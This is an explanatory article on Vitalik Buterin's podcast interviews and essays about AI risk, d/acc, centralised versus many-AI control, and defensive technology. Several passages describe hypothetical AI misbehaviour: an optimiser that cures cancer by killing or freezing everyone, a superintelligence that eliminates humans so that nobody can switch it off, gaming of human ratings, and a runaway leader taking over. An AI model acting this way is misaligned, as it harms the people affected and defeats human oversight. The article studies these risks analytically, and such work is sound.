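# Vitalik Buterin on AI risk and d/acc in podcasts and interviews

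## Buterin's interviews, essays and early statements on AI

Vitalik Buterin is a programmer and essayist who co-founded Ethereum, the second most valuable blockchain, after Bitcoin. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, so that no single company or government runs it. Ethereum also runs programs called smart contracts. Buterin was 19 when he created it. He has written about the dangers of AI since at least 2016, and since 2020 he has also discussed them in long podcast interviews and debates.

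Roberts (2023) wrote in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now* that by the end of 2023 Buterin's influence had spread "well beyond the world of crypto". AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, have more specific reasons to listen to him, including that he sends them his drafts. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something about as bad), commented on his 2016 essay before it came out. Tallinn and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also commented on a draft of *My techno-optimism* (2023).

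That essay appealed to people with very different views on AI. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, believed it might be the only thing ever shared with approval by both Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wants AI to advance quickly, and AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an account that posts warnings that AI could kill everyone. In July 2025 Buterin published a critique of AI 2027, a forecast of superhuman AI. The forecast's lead author, Kokotajlo (2025), posted it on the forum LessWrong the next day as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, joined the comments. In *AI #125*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called Buterin's points "good critiques", though he and Kokotajlo both wrote replies to them.

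Four of Buterin's essays matter most for comparison with what he says aloud:

- An essay of July 2016 on cryptoeconomics and existential risk. Cryptoeconomics is the design of systems that use cryptography, payments and penalties to keep self-interested people cooperating. Buterin argued that its practitioners and AI safety researchers work on nearly the same problem.
- *My techno-optimism*, of 27 November 2023, a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by Andreessen. Buterin shares the enthusiasm for technology but makes an exception for AI.
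- *d/acc: one year later* (2025), of 5 January, in which he takes up the complaint that building good technology is not enough if dangerous AI is only a few years off.
- *My response to AI 2027* (2025), of 10 July. In one ending of the scenario an AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are.

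Three terms recur throughout this material. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. Timelines are estimates of how many years remain until human-level or superintelligent AI. Buterin wrote in 2025 that his own extended past 2027. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably terrible outcome.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the view that technology, including AI, should advance as fast as possible. Buterin's alternative, d/acc, calls for speeding up technologies that favour defence. The "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. The central concept of d/acc is the offence/defence balance, which is how easy attack is compared with defence, given the available technology. For instance, better air filters in buildings make germ weapons less effective without helping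 anyone build them.

Polytheistic AI means a world of many AIs held by many people, companies and countries, with none dominant. A local model is an AI model people can run on their own consumer hardware. A brain-computer interface (BCI) passes signals between a brain and a computer. Uploading means copying a human mind into a computer to run there.

### The interviews

Computer scientist Lex Fridman interviewed Buterin on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020 (episode 80) and June 2021 (episode 188), mainly about cryptocurrency. AI took up far more of Buterin's interviews after his 2023 essay. Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman discussed the essay with him on their crypto show Bankless. Sina Habibian's *Vitalik Buterin on making sense in a changing world* (2024) ranged from prediction markets to living for a thousand years. Wiblin's interview, whose title begins *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration*,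 came out later that year. In 2025 Buterin appeared on Doom Debates, where Liron Shapira questions guests about extinction from AI.

The two most recent come from a16z, the venture capital firm that Andreessen co-founded. In *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), Buterin debates Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the e/acc movement. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (2026), Buterin, Dew and Pande discuss how people can use AI without depending on it too much.

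| Date | Show | Host | Subject | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Lex Fridman Podcast #80 | Lex Fridman | Ethereum and money, with AI at the end | Machine-made transcript |
| June 2021 | Lex Fridman Podcast #188 | Lex Fridman | Ethereum, with a short part on AI safety | Machine-made transcript |
| December 2023 | Bankless #200 | Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman | The 2023 essay and d/acc | Recording |
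| February 2024 | Habibian interview | Sina Habibian | Social technology, AI, timelines, BCIs | Recording, timestamped notes |
| 2024 | 80,000 Hours #194 | Rob Wiblin | d/acc and how to regulate AI | Publisher's full transcript |
| August 2025 | Doom Debates | Liron Shapira | Superintelligence and d/acc | Recording |
| March 2026 | a16z debate, reposted 9 April | Eddy Lazzarin | Whether anyone can or should steer AI progress | Recording, published summary |
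| May 2026 | a16z conversation | Sophia Dew and Binji Pande | Human agency and AI | Recording, published summary |

The machine-made transcripts are not always accurate. In the 2021 one, Buterin appears to complain about AI's "eligibility", but he evidently said "legibility", meaning how well people can understand what a system is doing. Fridman's early interviews contain little about AI. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's page for the 2021 episode, the AI safety segment starts at 2:18:08 and the next topic at 2:23:07, so the segment lasted five minutes in a conversation of about three hours.

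### A simple system directing a complex one

In 2020 Fridman asked whether AI and cryptocurrency had anything in common, and suggested that people in both fields worry about centralised control. Buterin instead pointed to alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people actually want, which he had thought about. When Fridman asked about the existential threat from AI, Buterin replied that it was "definitely one of the things I worry about".

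Buterin then said that in both AI and blockchains, people try to get a simple system to direct a more complex one. With AI, the simple system is people, and the complex system is whatever they end up releasing into the universe. With a blockchain, the simple system is an algorithm whose code is fixed and fully open, and the complex system is everyone who might take part, with all the strategies they might try.

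Directing people with code is hard because nobody can order strangers on an open network to behave. The code can only reward some actions and penalise others, and its designers must settle the rules before they know who will take part. Buterin gave Fridman a good example in 2021. Bitcoin can withstand attackers who hold up to half of the network's computing power if the other participants follow the rules honestly. In 2013 researchers considered participants who do whatever pays best, and the safe share dropped to somewhere between zero and 33%, depending on how messages travel across the network. They had found a strategy called selfish mining, in which participants keep a newly found block of transactions secret for a while so that rivals waste effort on an outdated version of the record. The code ran as written, so the weakness came from the designer's wrong assumption about how participants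 would behave.

Buterin already made this comparison in his 2016 essay, using playful IQ figures. In AI safety, agents with an IQ of 150 would have to control agents with an IQ of 6,000. In cryptoeconomics, rules with an IQ of about 5 have to control people with an IQ of 150. He also wrote in 2016 that the simple system cannot change once someone has created it. That condition fits blockchain code and an AI goal that programmers fix permanently, but it does not fit people, and Buterin left it out in 2020 when he named people as the simple system.

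The difference helps humans in one way, because people can notice a mistake and change course. But the comparison is too comforting in another way, because when blockchain code fails, people who are much smarter than the code can step in. Buterin wrote the 2016 essay during such a rescue. An attacker had exploited The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, by using its splitting function in a way its developers had not intended. Ethereum's users were debating a "hard fork", a change to the software that everyone runs, to recover the money. They had time to debate because The DAO's rules imposed a long delay on every action. If humans are the simple system and a superintelligence is the complex one, there is nobody smarter than the humans to step in and rescue them.

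### Why instructions fail

Buterin made a second argument in the 2021 interview, before Fridman had asked about AI. Fridman asked about the role of academic rigour in cryptocurrency, and Buterin answered that people overrate it, because protocols fail more often, and more seriously, for reasons outside the designers' model. He gave selfish mining as an example. He added that no formal language can fully describe what a designer is trying to achieve, and credited AI safety researchers with the discovery that "having a specification of what you want is an insanely hard problem". He said that the more powerful the optimiser receiving the instructions, the more careful its makers have to be.

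An optimiser is any system that searches for the action that scores best on some measure. The 2016 essay uses an example to show why an optimiser's power matters. If someone tells a superintelligent AI to cure cancer, it may work out that the most reliable method is to kill everyone, since dead people do not get cancer. If its makers then forbid killing, it may freeze everyone permanently instead. A weak optimiser with the same instruction would find only ordinary solutions, such as testing drugs, so the flaw in the instruction would do no harm and go unnoticed. A more powerful optimiser searches widely enough to find actions that satisfy the wording but defeat the purpose, and each patch rules out only one of them.

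The example comes from a time when many researchers expected programmers to write an AI's goal explicitly. Developers now train language models on human text and on ratings of their answers, and these models clearly recognise that a cure should leave the patient alive. This weakens the example, but it affects the argument less, because ratings, like written goals, are an imperfect measure of what people want. A strong enough optimiser can search for ways to score well without doing what the raters hoped for.

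### What cryptography can prove

When Fridman asked about AI safety, Buterin suggested that one challenge might be that AI is "not formal enough", which is a little surprising given his low opinion of rigour. He called this a faraway impression that could be wrong. As he saw it, practitioners collected tricks. Someone tries a change, sees classification accuracy rise from 0.684 to 0.773, and keeps it without knowing why it works. People who work this way cannot easily tell how their systems might fail. They could not even agree on whether models like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would keep getting more intelligent as they grew, or whether there were kinds of reasoning they would never be capable of. In 2024 he told Wiblin that scale might be the one big insight behind all the recent jumps. He saw much of AI safety research as an attempt to replace trial and error with explicit understanding,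 for example by looking inside a model to see how it reaches a classification.

For contrast he described how cryptographers work:

1. They choose a few mathematical problems that seem extremely hard. One is factoring, which means splitting a large number into the primes that multiply to give it. Another is the discrete logarithm problem on elliptic curves: given two points on a curve, find how many times one must add the first to itself to reach the second.
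2. They do not prove that these problems are hard. They rely on experience. Buterin told Fridman that people had tried for 40 years to find a fast way of factoring and had found nothing better than a method called the general number field sieve.
3. They build a larger system on top, and prove that anyone who could break the system could use the break to solve one of the hard problems.
4. It follows that if the problem really is hard, the system is secure.

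Buterin's example was the ZK-SNARK, a short proof that a statement is true which does not reveal the data behind it. Mathematicians can show that any method of producing a valid-looking ZK-SNARK for a false statement would also extract information from elliptic curves that nobody should be able to get. A reviewer checking whether the large system is safe can therefore concentrate on the curves, which many other people are also studying. Buterin admitted that the reasoning about the hard problems themselves remains informal, but it covers only a small number of them.

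Fridman wondered whether AI safety researchers could do something similar and get provable control over some part of an AI system. Buterin did not name such a part, but described where the method fails in his own field. He said the rules by which a blockchain's participants agree on a single history are "more an art than a science" because they depend on assumptions about people. These assumptions concern whether 51% of the participants are honest, whether the other 49% can organise their own fork if the majority is dishonest, and how the price of the coin will react. Designers can write down such assumptions and prove what follows from them, but mathematics cannot show which of the assumptions are true.

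The difficulty is greater for AI. A cryptographer can state exactly what counts as a break, such as an accepted proof of a false statement. Proving that an AI is aligned would first require stating exactly what people want, and Buterin had told Fridman a few minutes earlier that formal language cannot fully capture this. So his two remarks about rigour are compatible. He wanted more formal analysis in a field that had little of it, but did not expect it to settle the main question. For research in general, he recommended quick, rough work first, then public criticism, and formal treatment later.

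In the 2016 essay, Buterin wrote that nobody can prove in general that a program is honest, but programmers can prove narrower claims, such as that a fund cannot take a certain action in less than seven days, or that its human curators can vote to block the action for 48 hours. Similar proofs might rule out simple bugs in an AI's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour. He also liked the idea of giving curators enough power to rescue a fund from an attack but too little to carry out a serious one themselves, and saw a similarity to research on AI systems that people can safely interrupt. He thought the biggest lesson others could take from crypto was decentralisation, which in this essay meant only that separate teams should build the same component independently, so that one team's mistake does not end up in every version. This protects only against mistakes that the teams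 do not share.

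## Why he fears superintelligence, and who he thinks should control it

In the 2024 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin said the big question about AI is which earlier events to compare it with. He asked, "is AI the next big tool or is AI the alternative to man?" AI may continue 500 years of inventions like the printing press, which angered many people but turned out to be good for them. Or it may belong to a much rarer kind of event, in which a more intelligent or more powerful species replaces a weaker one, often cruelly.

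Wiblin thought AI could plausibly be both, and asked how anyone could tell. Buterin agreed that AI had so far been a tool, but he was extrapolating from a pattern in which people keep naming some ability that only humans have, AI acquires it, and they name another. He thought that in 2022 or 2023 AI had passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. He expected future historians to date the start of roughly human-level AI to those years.

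This shows that AI is becoming more capable, but to be a rival species rather than a tool, it would also have to pursue its own goals. *My techno-optimism* covers this step with an argument that researchers call instrumental convergence. Whatever goal a superintelligence has, it can probably achieve more of it if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. Humans use resources and might switch it off, so it could have reason to get rid of them even if it doesn't hate them.

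If AI is more like a species than the printing press, technology's good record is much less reassuring. Buterin's essay includes a chart of life expectancy that shows drops from the world wars, the Great Leap Forward and the Spanish flu, but the long-term rise outweighs each of them. He told Wiblin that Germany was a significantly better place to live in 1955 than in 1930. Such recoveries depend on survivors, and he wrote in the essay that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would leave pockets of civilisation to rebuild from, while a superintelligence that turned against humanity might leave nobody, even on Mars.

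### His p(doom), and why he lowered it

Buterin put his p(doom) at around 10% in 2023. In spring 2024 he told Wiblin it had fallen to "maybe 9%, maybe 8%". Both figures are close to the survey result he cites in *My techno-optimism*, in which machine learning researchers in 2022 gave, on average, a 5–10% chance that AI kills everyone.

Wiblin, whose own estimate was similar, complained that a risk near 10% is almost the most inconvenient to have because it is unclear what to do. He said he would speed AI up for its benefits if the risk were one in 1,000, and that carrying on as now would be crazy if it were one in two. Buterin compared this with COVID-19, which he thought was so hard politically because it was only moderately bad medically. He said nobody would have cared if it had been no worse than flu, and everyone would have agreed to close everything in January and February 2020 if it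 had killed 45% of those infected.

He lowered the figure mainly because AI seemed to be advancing more slowly than many people had expected. The change from March 2022 to March 2023 felt bigger to him than the change over the following year. In early 2023, Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, called a user its enemy and frightened many people into taking AI risk seriously. Impressive video generation followed in the next year, but he found the progress "relatively more incremental". He concluded that the scenarios in which everything goes wrong within five years had become less likely.

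He may have been right about that one year, but the slowdown did not last. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, in hours of work for a skilled person. METR's original plot showed that length doubling every four months. Its November 2026 update adds much longer tasks and shows some abilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are among those improving fast. Work that needs judgement is a partial exception. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

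Buterin's own timelines also shortened. By January 2025 he was writing that superintelligence could arrive in as little as five years, Bitcoinist reported. Faster progress removes the main reason he gave for lowering his p(doom). It does not by itself determine what the figure should be now, because that also depends on how well people can control AI and defend themselves against it.

Buterin offered two explanations for the slowdown, and neither looks strong today. The first was that AI companies might be able to gain from scale only once, by learning to spend a billion dollars on training instead of a hundred. Wiblin objected that GPT-4 had cost about $100 million, far less than a large technology company could afford, and Buterin accepted that spending might eventually reach a trillion. Since then, companies have also found gains elsewhere, notably in reinforcement learning, which trains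 a model by rewarding successful attempts. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives reinforcement learning as an example of AI progress becoming easier.

The other explanation was that AI companies had become more careful. He suggested that without the idea of AI safety, GPT-4.5 might already have been out and "significantly scarier", but he was not convinced of this. Later in the same interview he said that OpenAI was definitely not on the side of advancing safety, though he softened this slightly when Wiblin pointed out that people argue it both ways. He was more convincing when he said that AI risk was no longer "an obscure nerd interest", since public concern can put pressure on companies even when they become less careful.

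### A government that nobody can escape

Buterin thinks his 2023 essay reached people on both sides because it took the danger that AI could create a totalitarian world government as seriously as extinction. In the interview he gave the example of Russia, where the police let a protest happen and then use AI and the cameras that are everywhere to identify who took part and, if they can, who the influential people were. Days, weeks or months later, those people get a knock on the door at two in the morning. Buterin believed Russia had used the same method in the parts of Ukraine it occupied in March 2022, where it first let people protest and later took many of them away to be tortured.

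AI reduces the number of people a tyrant needs. The example of night arrests does not by itself show that AI makes tyranny worse, since secret police made them long before facial recognition. But a state that relies on informers, clerks and soldiers has to keep them loyal, and they can refuse an order. *My techno-optimism* draws a comparison with OpenAI, which served more than a hundred million customers with about 500 employees. Buterin feared that the same management technology would let a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, keep control of a whole country.

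Because of this second fear, Buterin rejects what he calls the naive solution to the first, which is to give one powerful organisation control of all advanced AI. The organisation would have to be very strong, because the temptation to cheat would be enormous. A company that built something just short of a lethal superintelligence could make trillions of dollars, and a country that did so might take over the world. Buterin told Wiblin that all kinds of factions would try to seize such a strong organisation for their own purposes. It might begin by banning a little work on superintelligence and go on to ban genetic engineering that makes people more intelligent, which he favours.

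Wiblin suspected that much of the disagreement over AI risk is about trust in authority. He attributed his own trust to growing up in Australia, which had one of the more benevolent governments. Buterin answered, "I am from Mother Russia." But he did not accept that only libertarians distrust authority. Governments distrust one another too, and many countries ban American technology partly because they fear American spying. As a test, he suggested that people who would let their own government run the world imagine giving the job to a major government picked at random, which could be the American, Russian or Chinese one. Even someone content with the American government could not know who would lead it, since prediction markets at the time gave Donald Trump a 52% chance of winning the 2024 election and Joe Biden 35%.

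The test is a good one for a world body that nobody has designed yet, but it is less fair to proposals that divide power, such as a treaty that lets several governments inspect one another. When Wiblin asked whether people could build an authority that sceptics would hate less, Buterin called the question challenging and offered conditions for such an authority more than a design. He said people want bright lines, both to stop AI from destroying humanity and to stop the authority from enforcing one side's politics. Nuclear weapons allowed such a line, and intrusive inspections have stayed limited to them. He did not know what the equivalent would be for AI.

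He also wanted AI safety to be defined as narrowly as possible. The United Nations won wide acceptance partly because its founders kept it weak, and he thought countries would have been much less willing to join if it had also tried to settle many human rights disputes. He cited Google's Gemini model as a warning, because in early 2024 it produced pictures of ethnically diverse German soldiers from 1943. Buterin thought such episodes turned people against the idea of AI safety, because people took it to mean enforcing someone else's politics.

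### One AI or many

Buterin gave Wiblin the case for central control without endorsing it. He said it would let somebody switch off a superintelligence that became dangerous. It would also slow the race, because rivals would no longer feel they had to go faster to stop someone else from winning and taking over the world. Wiblin added that countries might feel less pressure to put AI into every part of their armed forces.

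A milder version, which some AI safety researchers call a pivotal act, uses a superintelligence only once. The AI makes the world easier to defend and then stops. In Buterin's example, it would develop all the defensive technologies that d/acc calls for and burn every large collection of AI chips, which would give people a couple more decades. Supporters argue that an AI for one act is easier to build and agree on than an AI that governs. But an AI that can destroy every data centre on Earth can do much else, and people would have to trust it to stop.

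The alternative is polytheistic AI. Its supporters argue that nobody could take over, because nobody would control most of the AIs. Buterin said that any political theory based on history before superintelligence would clearly favour this over building one god and hoping it goes well. *My techno-optimism* describes nine polls in which he asked whether people would rather have advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolised by a single group. A majority chose delay every time, though many respondents were probably his own followers.

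He doubts whether a world of many AIs would last. In the essay he drew on his experience with Ethereum, whose community does not want too many participants to depend on the same software. One program, Prysm, once ran more than 70% of the network's validators, the computers that check new blocks. Its share fell below 45% only because people noticed the problem and worked together to fix it, not because of market forces. Among superintelligent AIs, he wrote, the strongest might pull ahead very quickly, and then no force could restore the balance.

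Wiblin raised an even earlier problem, which is that the first vastly superhuman AI will probably belong to a large company or a government, and it is hard to see why the owner would give it away. Buterin said many people in crypto believe this, and repeated the investor Peter Thiel's line that AI is the technology of centralisation and crypto the technology of decentralisation. People who work in AI have a reason to believe the more flattering view that their own AI is good and other people's is dangerous. Buterin pointed out that OpenAI began as an attempt to keep Google from controlling the future of AI.

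### Why a small lead could become a large one

Buterin gave Wiblin a mathematical explanation of the instability. If every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if they grow faster than that, any AI that is slightly ahead gets further ahead.

In an example with invented numbers, one AI starts with a capability of 1.1 and its rival with 1.0. Under exponential growth, both gain the same percentage in any given period, so the first stays 1.1 times as capable as the second. But suppose the percentage rises with capability, because a better AI is better at improving itself. The simplest case is growth in proportion to the square of capability. An AI that starts at x0 then has capability x = x0/(1 − x0·t) at time t.

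| Time | Leader | Rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

Just after 0.9 the formula gives the leader infinite capability. That cannot happen, so a shortage of chips, energy or ideas would have to slow the leader first. Until then the rival reaches each level about 0.09 units of time after the leader, whether that level is 2 or 100. But the leader gains more and more during that interval. A two-month lag may be safe when two months bring a slightly better product, but leave a company helpless once they bring a tenfold gain.

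Buterin's worst case is what he called a step function, in which somebody discovers nanotechnology, a better algorithm or a way to multiply computing power by 100, and immediately uses it to find all the other improvements before anyone else. If the leader starts 1.1 times ahead, a hundredfold jump would put it 110 times ahead, while the same jump for the rival would put the rival about 91 times ahead. A small early lead therefore hardly matters, and whoever makes the discovery wins. He doubted that competitors in such an unpredictable environment would be "horses that roughly stay within sight of each other".

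The argument assumes that each AI improves on its own, but companies hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and copy each other's products, which helps those behind catch up. Buterin himself makes a similar objection to AI 2027.

In November 2026 METR assessed Anthropic, a leading AI company, and found some evidence that AI speeds up its own development. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds even better AI.

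The growth in the table requires the rate to keep rising, so a single doubling is not enough. Davidson describes a loop in which better AI does more research work, that work has to produce more total research progress, and that progress has to produce better AI. He thinks the first link is much stronger than he used to believe, but that researchers may later run short of computing power for their experiments, so he calls runaway growth "far from inevitable". Buterin's argument also depends on whether the acceleration is shared, which METR's result can't show because it covers only one company. If every leading company speeds up equally, the ratios between them can stay the same.

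### Open-source AI and the laptop exemption

Wiblin asked whether any policy could reduce the dangers of AI without handing more power to a central authority. Buterin suggested that AI regulation should explicitly exempt local models, which people run on their own computers. He was using such models himself and had just bought a laptop with a graphics chip to run them. He had made some of the pictures in his recent blog posts with one of them, the image generator Stable Diffusion.

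He listed what users gain from running an open model on their own machine:

- Nobody can withdraw the service, or change it and upset the way they work.
- They can use it with private data without sending the data to anyone.
- They can fine-tune it, meaning train it a little further, for their own purposes.

He argued that these advantages belong only to models small enough for people to run at home. Hardly anyone has the computers to run or adjust a bigger one, so regulating the biggest models would barely affect ordinary users of open-source AI. He had discussed rules based on scale with people working on AI regulation in the British government, and said they liked the idea. Another possibility was to separate models by use, depending on their training data. In either case, he wanted hobbyists to know, without hiring a lawyer, that the government would leave them alone.

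He understated how much is at stake with larger models. A hospital or university can run a large open model on rented computers and fine-tune it on its own records, and no supplier can alter that model. A rule that covers every model too big for a laptop could take these benefits away from such organisations.

An exemption defined by consumer hardware also lets in more powerful models every year, as chips improve and developers fit more ability into small models. Buterin told Wiblin that any delay is only temporary, because after enough years "even a laptop is going to be ASI", or artificial superintelligence. A fixed limit on capability would keep the exemption from expanding, but somebody would have to test the models, and hobbyists would lose the simple rule he wanted for them.

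Above all, the exemption does not settle who should control frontier models, the most capable ones and the source of both his fears. A private model on a laptop protects its owner from a supplier that spies or changes its terms, but it does little to balance the power of a company with a data centre full of stronger AIs. Buterin expected the proposal to win over some people who distrust regulation but far from all of them, since e/acc companies building frontier models want those left unregulated too. *My techno-optimism* did not settle the question of control either. It described the weaknesses of both central control and polytheistic AI, then turned to merging humans with AI as a way to avoid choosing between them.

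Open source came up again in the March 2026 debate with Verdon, who is known online as Beff Jezos. Shaw Walters, founder of the AI company Eliza Labs, also took part. a16z crypto's episode page, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, lists about 18 minutes on open source, open hardware and local intelligence, but doesn't give either man's position on them. It describes d/acc as an attempt to avoid both concentrated power and loss of control, the two dangers Buterin described to Wiblin in 2024.

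Open hardware, meaning chips whose designs anyone can inspect and use, could address a weakness in the laptop proposal. People who run an open model at home still depend on the few companies that design and make the chips, and a government could pressure those companies. Verdon has a commercial interest in the subject because his company, Extropic, develops new kinds of chips for AI. Open hardware would both help and hinder Buterin's aims, because designs that free people from a chip supplier would also make it harder for anyone to limit the computing power that goes into a superintelligence.

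## Defensive technology and buying time

Buterin does not expect a world authority over AI to stay harmless, or a balance among many AIs to last. His programme, d/acc, would make attacks harder so that people depend less on either. He began his explanation of it in the 2024 80,000 Hours interview with geography. He called Switzerland the land where "nobody knows who the president is", and attributed its liberal government partly to its mountains, which protected it while the Nazis surrounded it for about four years. He also drew on Sarah Paine, a historian of strategy, who contrasts maritime and continental powers. Islanders who live by sea trade, like the British, are more likely to be open-minded and democratic. On the Mongolian steppe nothing stops an invading army, so people either conquer their neighbours or fall to them, and Buterin thinks this breeds tyranny. D/acc aims to use technology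 to protect people in much the same way that mountains and seas do.

The examples are weaker than they sound. Afghanistan is also mountainous, and the British, safe on their island, ruled much of the world by force. But the case for d/acc depends only on a more modest claim, that people who can protect themselves have less reason to hand power to a protector.

Buterin presented the idea to a crypto audience in December 2023, on episode 200 of Bankless. Wiblin disliked how that show framed the debate. He remembered one host saying that e/acc was for technology and effective altruism was against it. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and many worry about AI. Wiblin objected that nearly everyone in the argument wants all the useful technologies eventually and disagrees only about the order. Buterin said the two camps had been on the same side as recently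 as 2020, but he thought the disagreement was deep, because enforcing a pause might require something close to a world government.

d/acc counts cryptography among its defences, which also addressed a doubt people in crypto had about their own work. In 2023, Buterin sensed that many Ethereum people wondered what the point of their work was while AI was "doing this whole totally crazy thing". Bitcoin's founding ideas came out of the 2008 financial crisis, and he thought people now cared less about finance and more about AI and war.

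### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides defence into four categories. Two are physical, one against large threats and one against microscopic ones such as viruses. The other two, cyberdefence and information defence, are digital.

Large-scale physical defence includes weapons, and Buterin pointed out that Ukraine, with almost no navy, had cheaply destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. But he is wary of military technology, since someone who starts building it because of Ukraine may find a completely different war going on in Gaza a year later. He prefers technologies that help people survive. Starlink, the satellite internet service, keeps people connected with little equipment on the ground, and he would like "the Starlink of electricity", meaning independent solar power for every home and village, and something similar for food. He thinks broken supply chains would cause most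 of the deaths in a serious nuclear war, rather than the explosions and radiation.

Cyberdefence covers attacks where any reasonable person would agree who the attacker is. Buterin's example was the CAPTCHA, the puzzle in which website visitors click on fire hydrants to prove they are human. People who use privacy software or live in countries that rich countries distrust see these puzzles constantly. A zero-knowledge proof could instead show that a visitor holds a valid identity document without revealing whose it is. The proof would also produce an identifier that stayed the same each time that person generated a proof, so nobody could pose as a million visitors.

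With scams and misinformation, people often disagree about who the attacker is. Buterin noted that some Bitcoin supporters would proudly call Ethereum a scam. He therefore wants information defences that don't rely on an authority to decide what is true, and his favourite is Community Notes, which lets users of X attach corrections to posts. Its algorithm estimates how helpful each note is, how friendly each reader is to notes in general, and where both stand on a political scale, which Buterin calls polarity. It looks for the values that best reproduce all the votes:

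predicted vote = reader's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (reader's polarity × note's polarity)

Suppose 80 readers with a polarity of +1 vote for a note and 20 readers with a polarity of −1 vote against it. A simple count would publish the note. The algorithm can explain all 100 votes by giving the note a polarity of +1 and a helpfulness of zero, so the note stays hidden. It rates notes as helpful when both sides like them.

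Buterin looked through the top-rated notes and thought the method worked. One note corrected a post by the novelist Stephen King, who had given a monthly figure for COVID-19 deaths as a daily one. But during the war in Gaza some notes appeared a day late, after people had made up their minds, and some people complained that Russian accounts were voting notes down. He suggested giving more weight to people whose early votes match the consensus two days later. He also wants designers to prove limits on the damage that fake accounts can do. In a funding scheme of his own, an attacker with k accounts can take at most an amount proportional to k². This limit is loose, since an attacker with ten times as many accounts could still take up to a hundred times as much.

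### The plague example

Buterin's most detailed case for d/acc is a plague that someone releases on purpose. He gave it the worst figures he could. It kills 45% of the people it infects, spreads through the air, takes a long time to cause symptoms and has an R0 of 18. R0 is the number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. Today, he said, such a plague would reach every major city before anyone worked out how to respond. He then described what a better-prepared world would do:

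1. Detect it early. Laboratories would test sewage for unusual germs, and anyone could search social media for spikes in people reporting that they feel ill. He thought good monitoring of public sources might have caught COVID-19 about a month sooner. If the tools were open to everyone, a single government could not hide an outbreak.
2. Clean the air. Filters or ultraviolet light in every room would remove the average virus particle in about a minute instead of an hour. Buterin thought this might cut R0 from 18 to 9 or less without anyone having to change their behaviour.
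3. Make a vaccine within days of reading the virus's genetic sequence. He favours nasal vaccines, which may block transmission better than the first COVID-19 vaccines and which people can take without a specialist. He imagined a printer in every village making them.

If each case would infect 18 people, an outbreak shrinks only when more than 17 of those 18 are immune, or 94%. In general, the threshold is 1 − 1/R0. At an R0 of 9 it is still 89%, so filtering alone would not stop the plague. The table adds a vaccine that makes 90% of recipients immune, and a row in which masks and nasal sprays halve R0 again. The last column starts from one case and assumes nobody is immune yet.

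| R0 | Share who must be immune | Share who must take the vaccine | New cases in the fifth round of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 94% | Impossible | 1.9 million |
| 9 | 89% | 99% | 59,000 |
| 4.5 | 78% | 86% | 1,800 |

At an R0 of 18, this vaccine would fail even if everyone took it. Halving R0 makes success barely possible and also cuts the fifth round of cases by a factor of 32, which gives the vaccine makers time. The measures are therefore much more effective together than separately.

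Buterin's figures also show that the filters are limited by how many infections happen where they don't help, for example at close range or in homes without them. If particles last a minute instead of an hour, the air holds about one-sixtieth as many. If every infection came through filtered air, and risk rose in proportion to the amount of virus, R0 would drop to 0.3. It would stay as high as 9 only if about half of all infections happened where filters don't help. For filters alone to stop the plague, about 96% of infections would have to come through filtered air.

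### Money, relabelling and short timelines

Buterin told Wiblin that nearly everyone agrees with d/acc in principle, but that a common criticism is about who will pay for it. He stated the objection himself, asking whether there is room for the word "should" when investors want profit and governments want votes at the next election. He said that many of the missing defences against disease need no authoritarian measures and would cost at most $5 billion of public money, but that governments had lost interest. He dated the end of COVID-19 as a media event to 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

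Some of the money for defensive technology has come from Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency. In 2021 its makers gave Buterin a large share of the coins. He passed many of them to an Indian COVID-19 relief fund, expecting it to raise at most $25 million before the price collapsed, but it raised $470 million. More than half went to the pandemic response and medical infrastructure in India, and another part went to Balvi, which funds open-source work on airborne disease. Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, also launched a programme for defensive companies after his essay, with an option to invest $250,000 in each. This money is useful, but neither a crypto bubble nor a startup fund can provide the steady buyer needed to put air filters in every building.

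A related worry is that companies will call whatever they already do d/acc. Wiblin said e/acc supporters fear that opponents of a technology will always say people should work on something more defensive. Buterin answered that safety advocates could fear the opposite, that accelerationists will describe their own products as defensive. He had seen this in Ethereum, where his blog posts produced "10% change of behaviour, but 90% re-narrativising existing behaviour". He accepted that a good slogan has to change what people do, but said this is true of any ideology.

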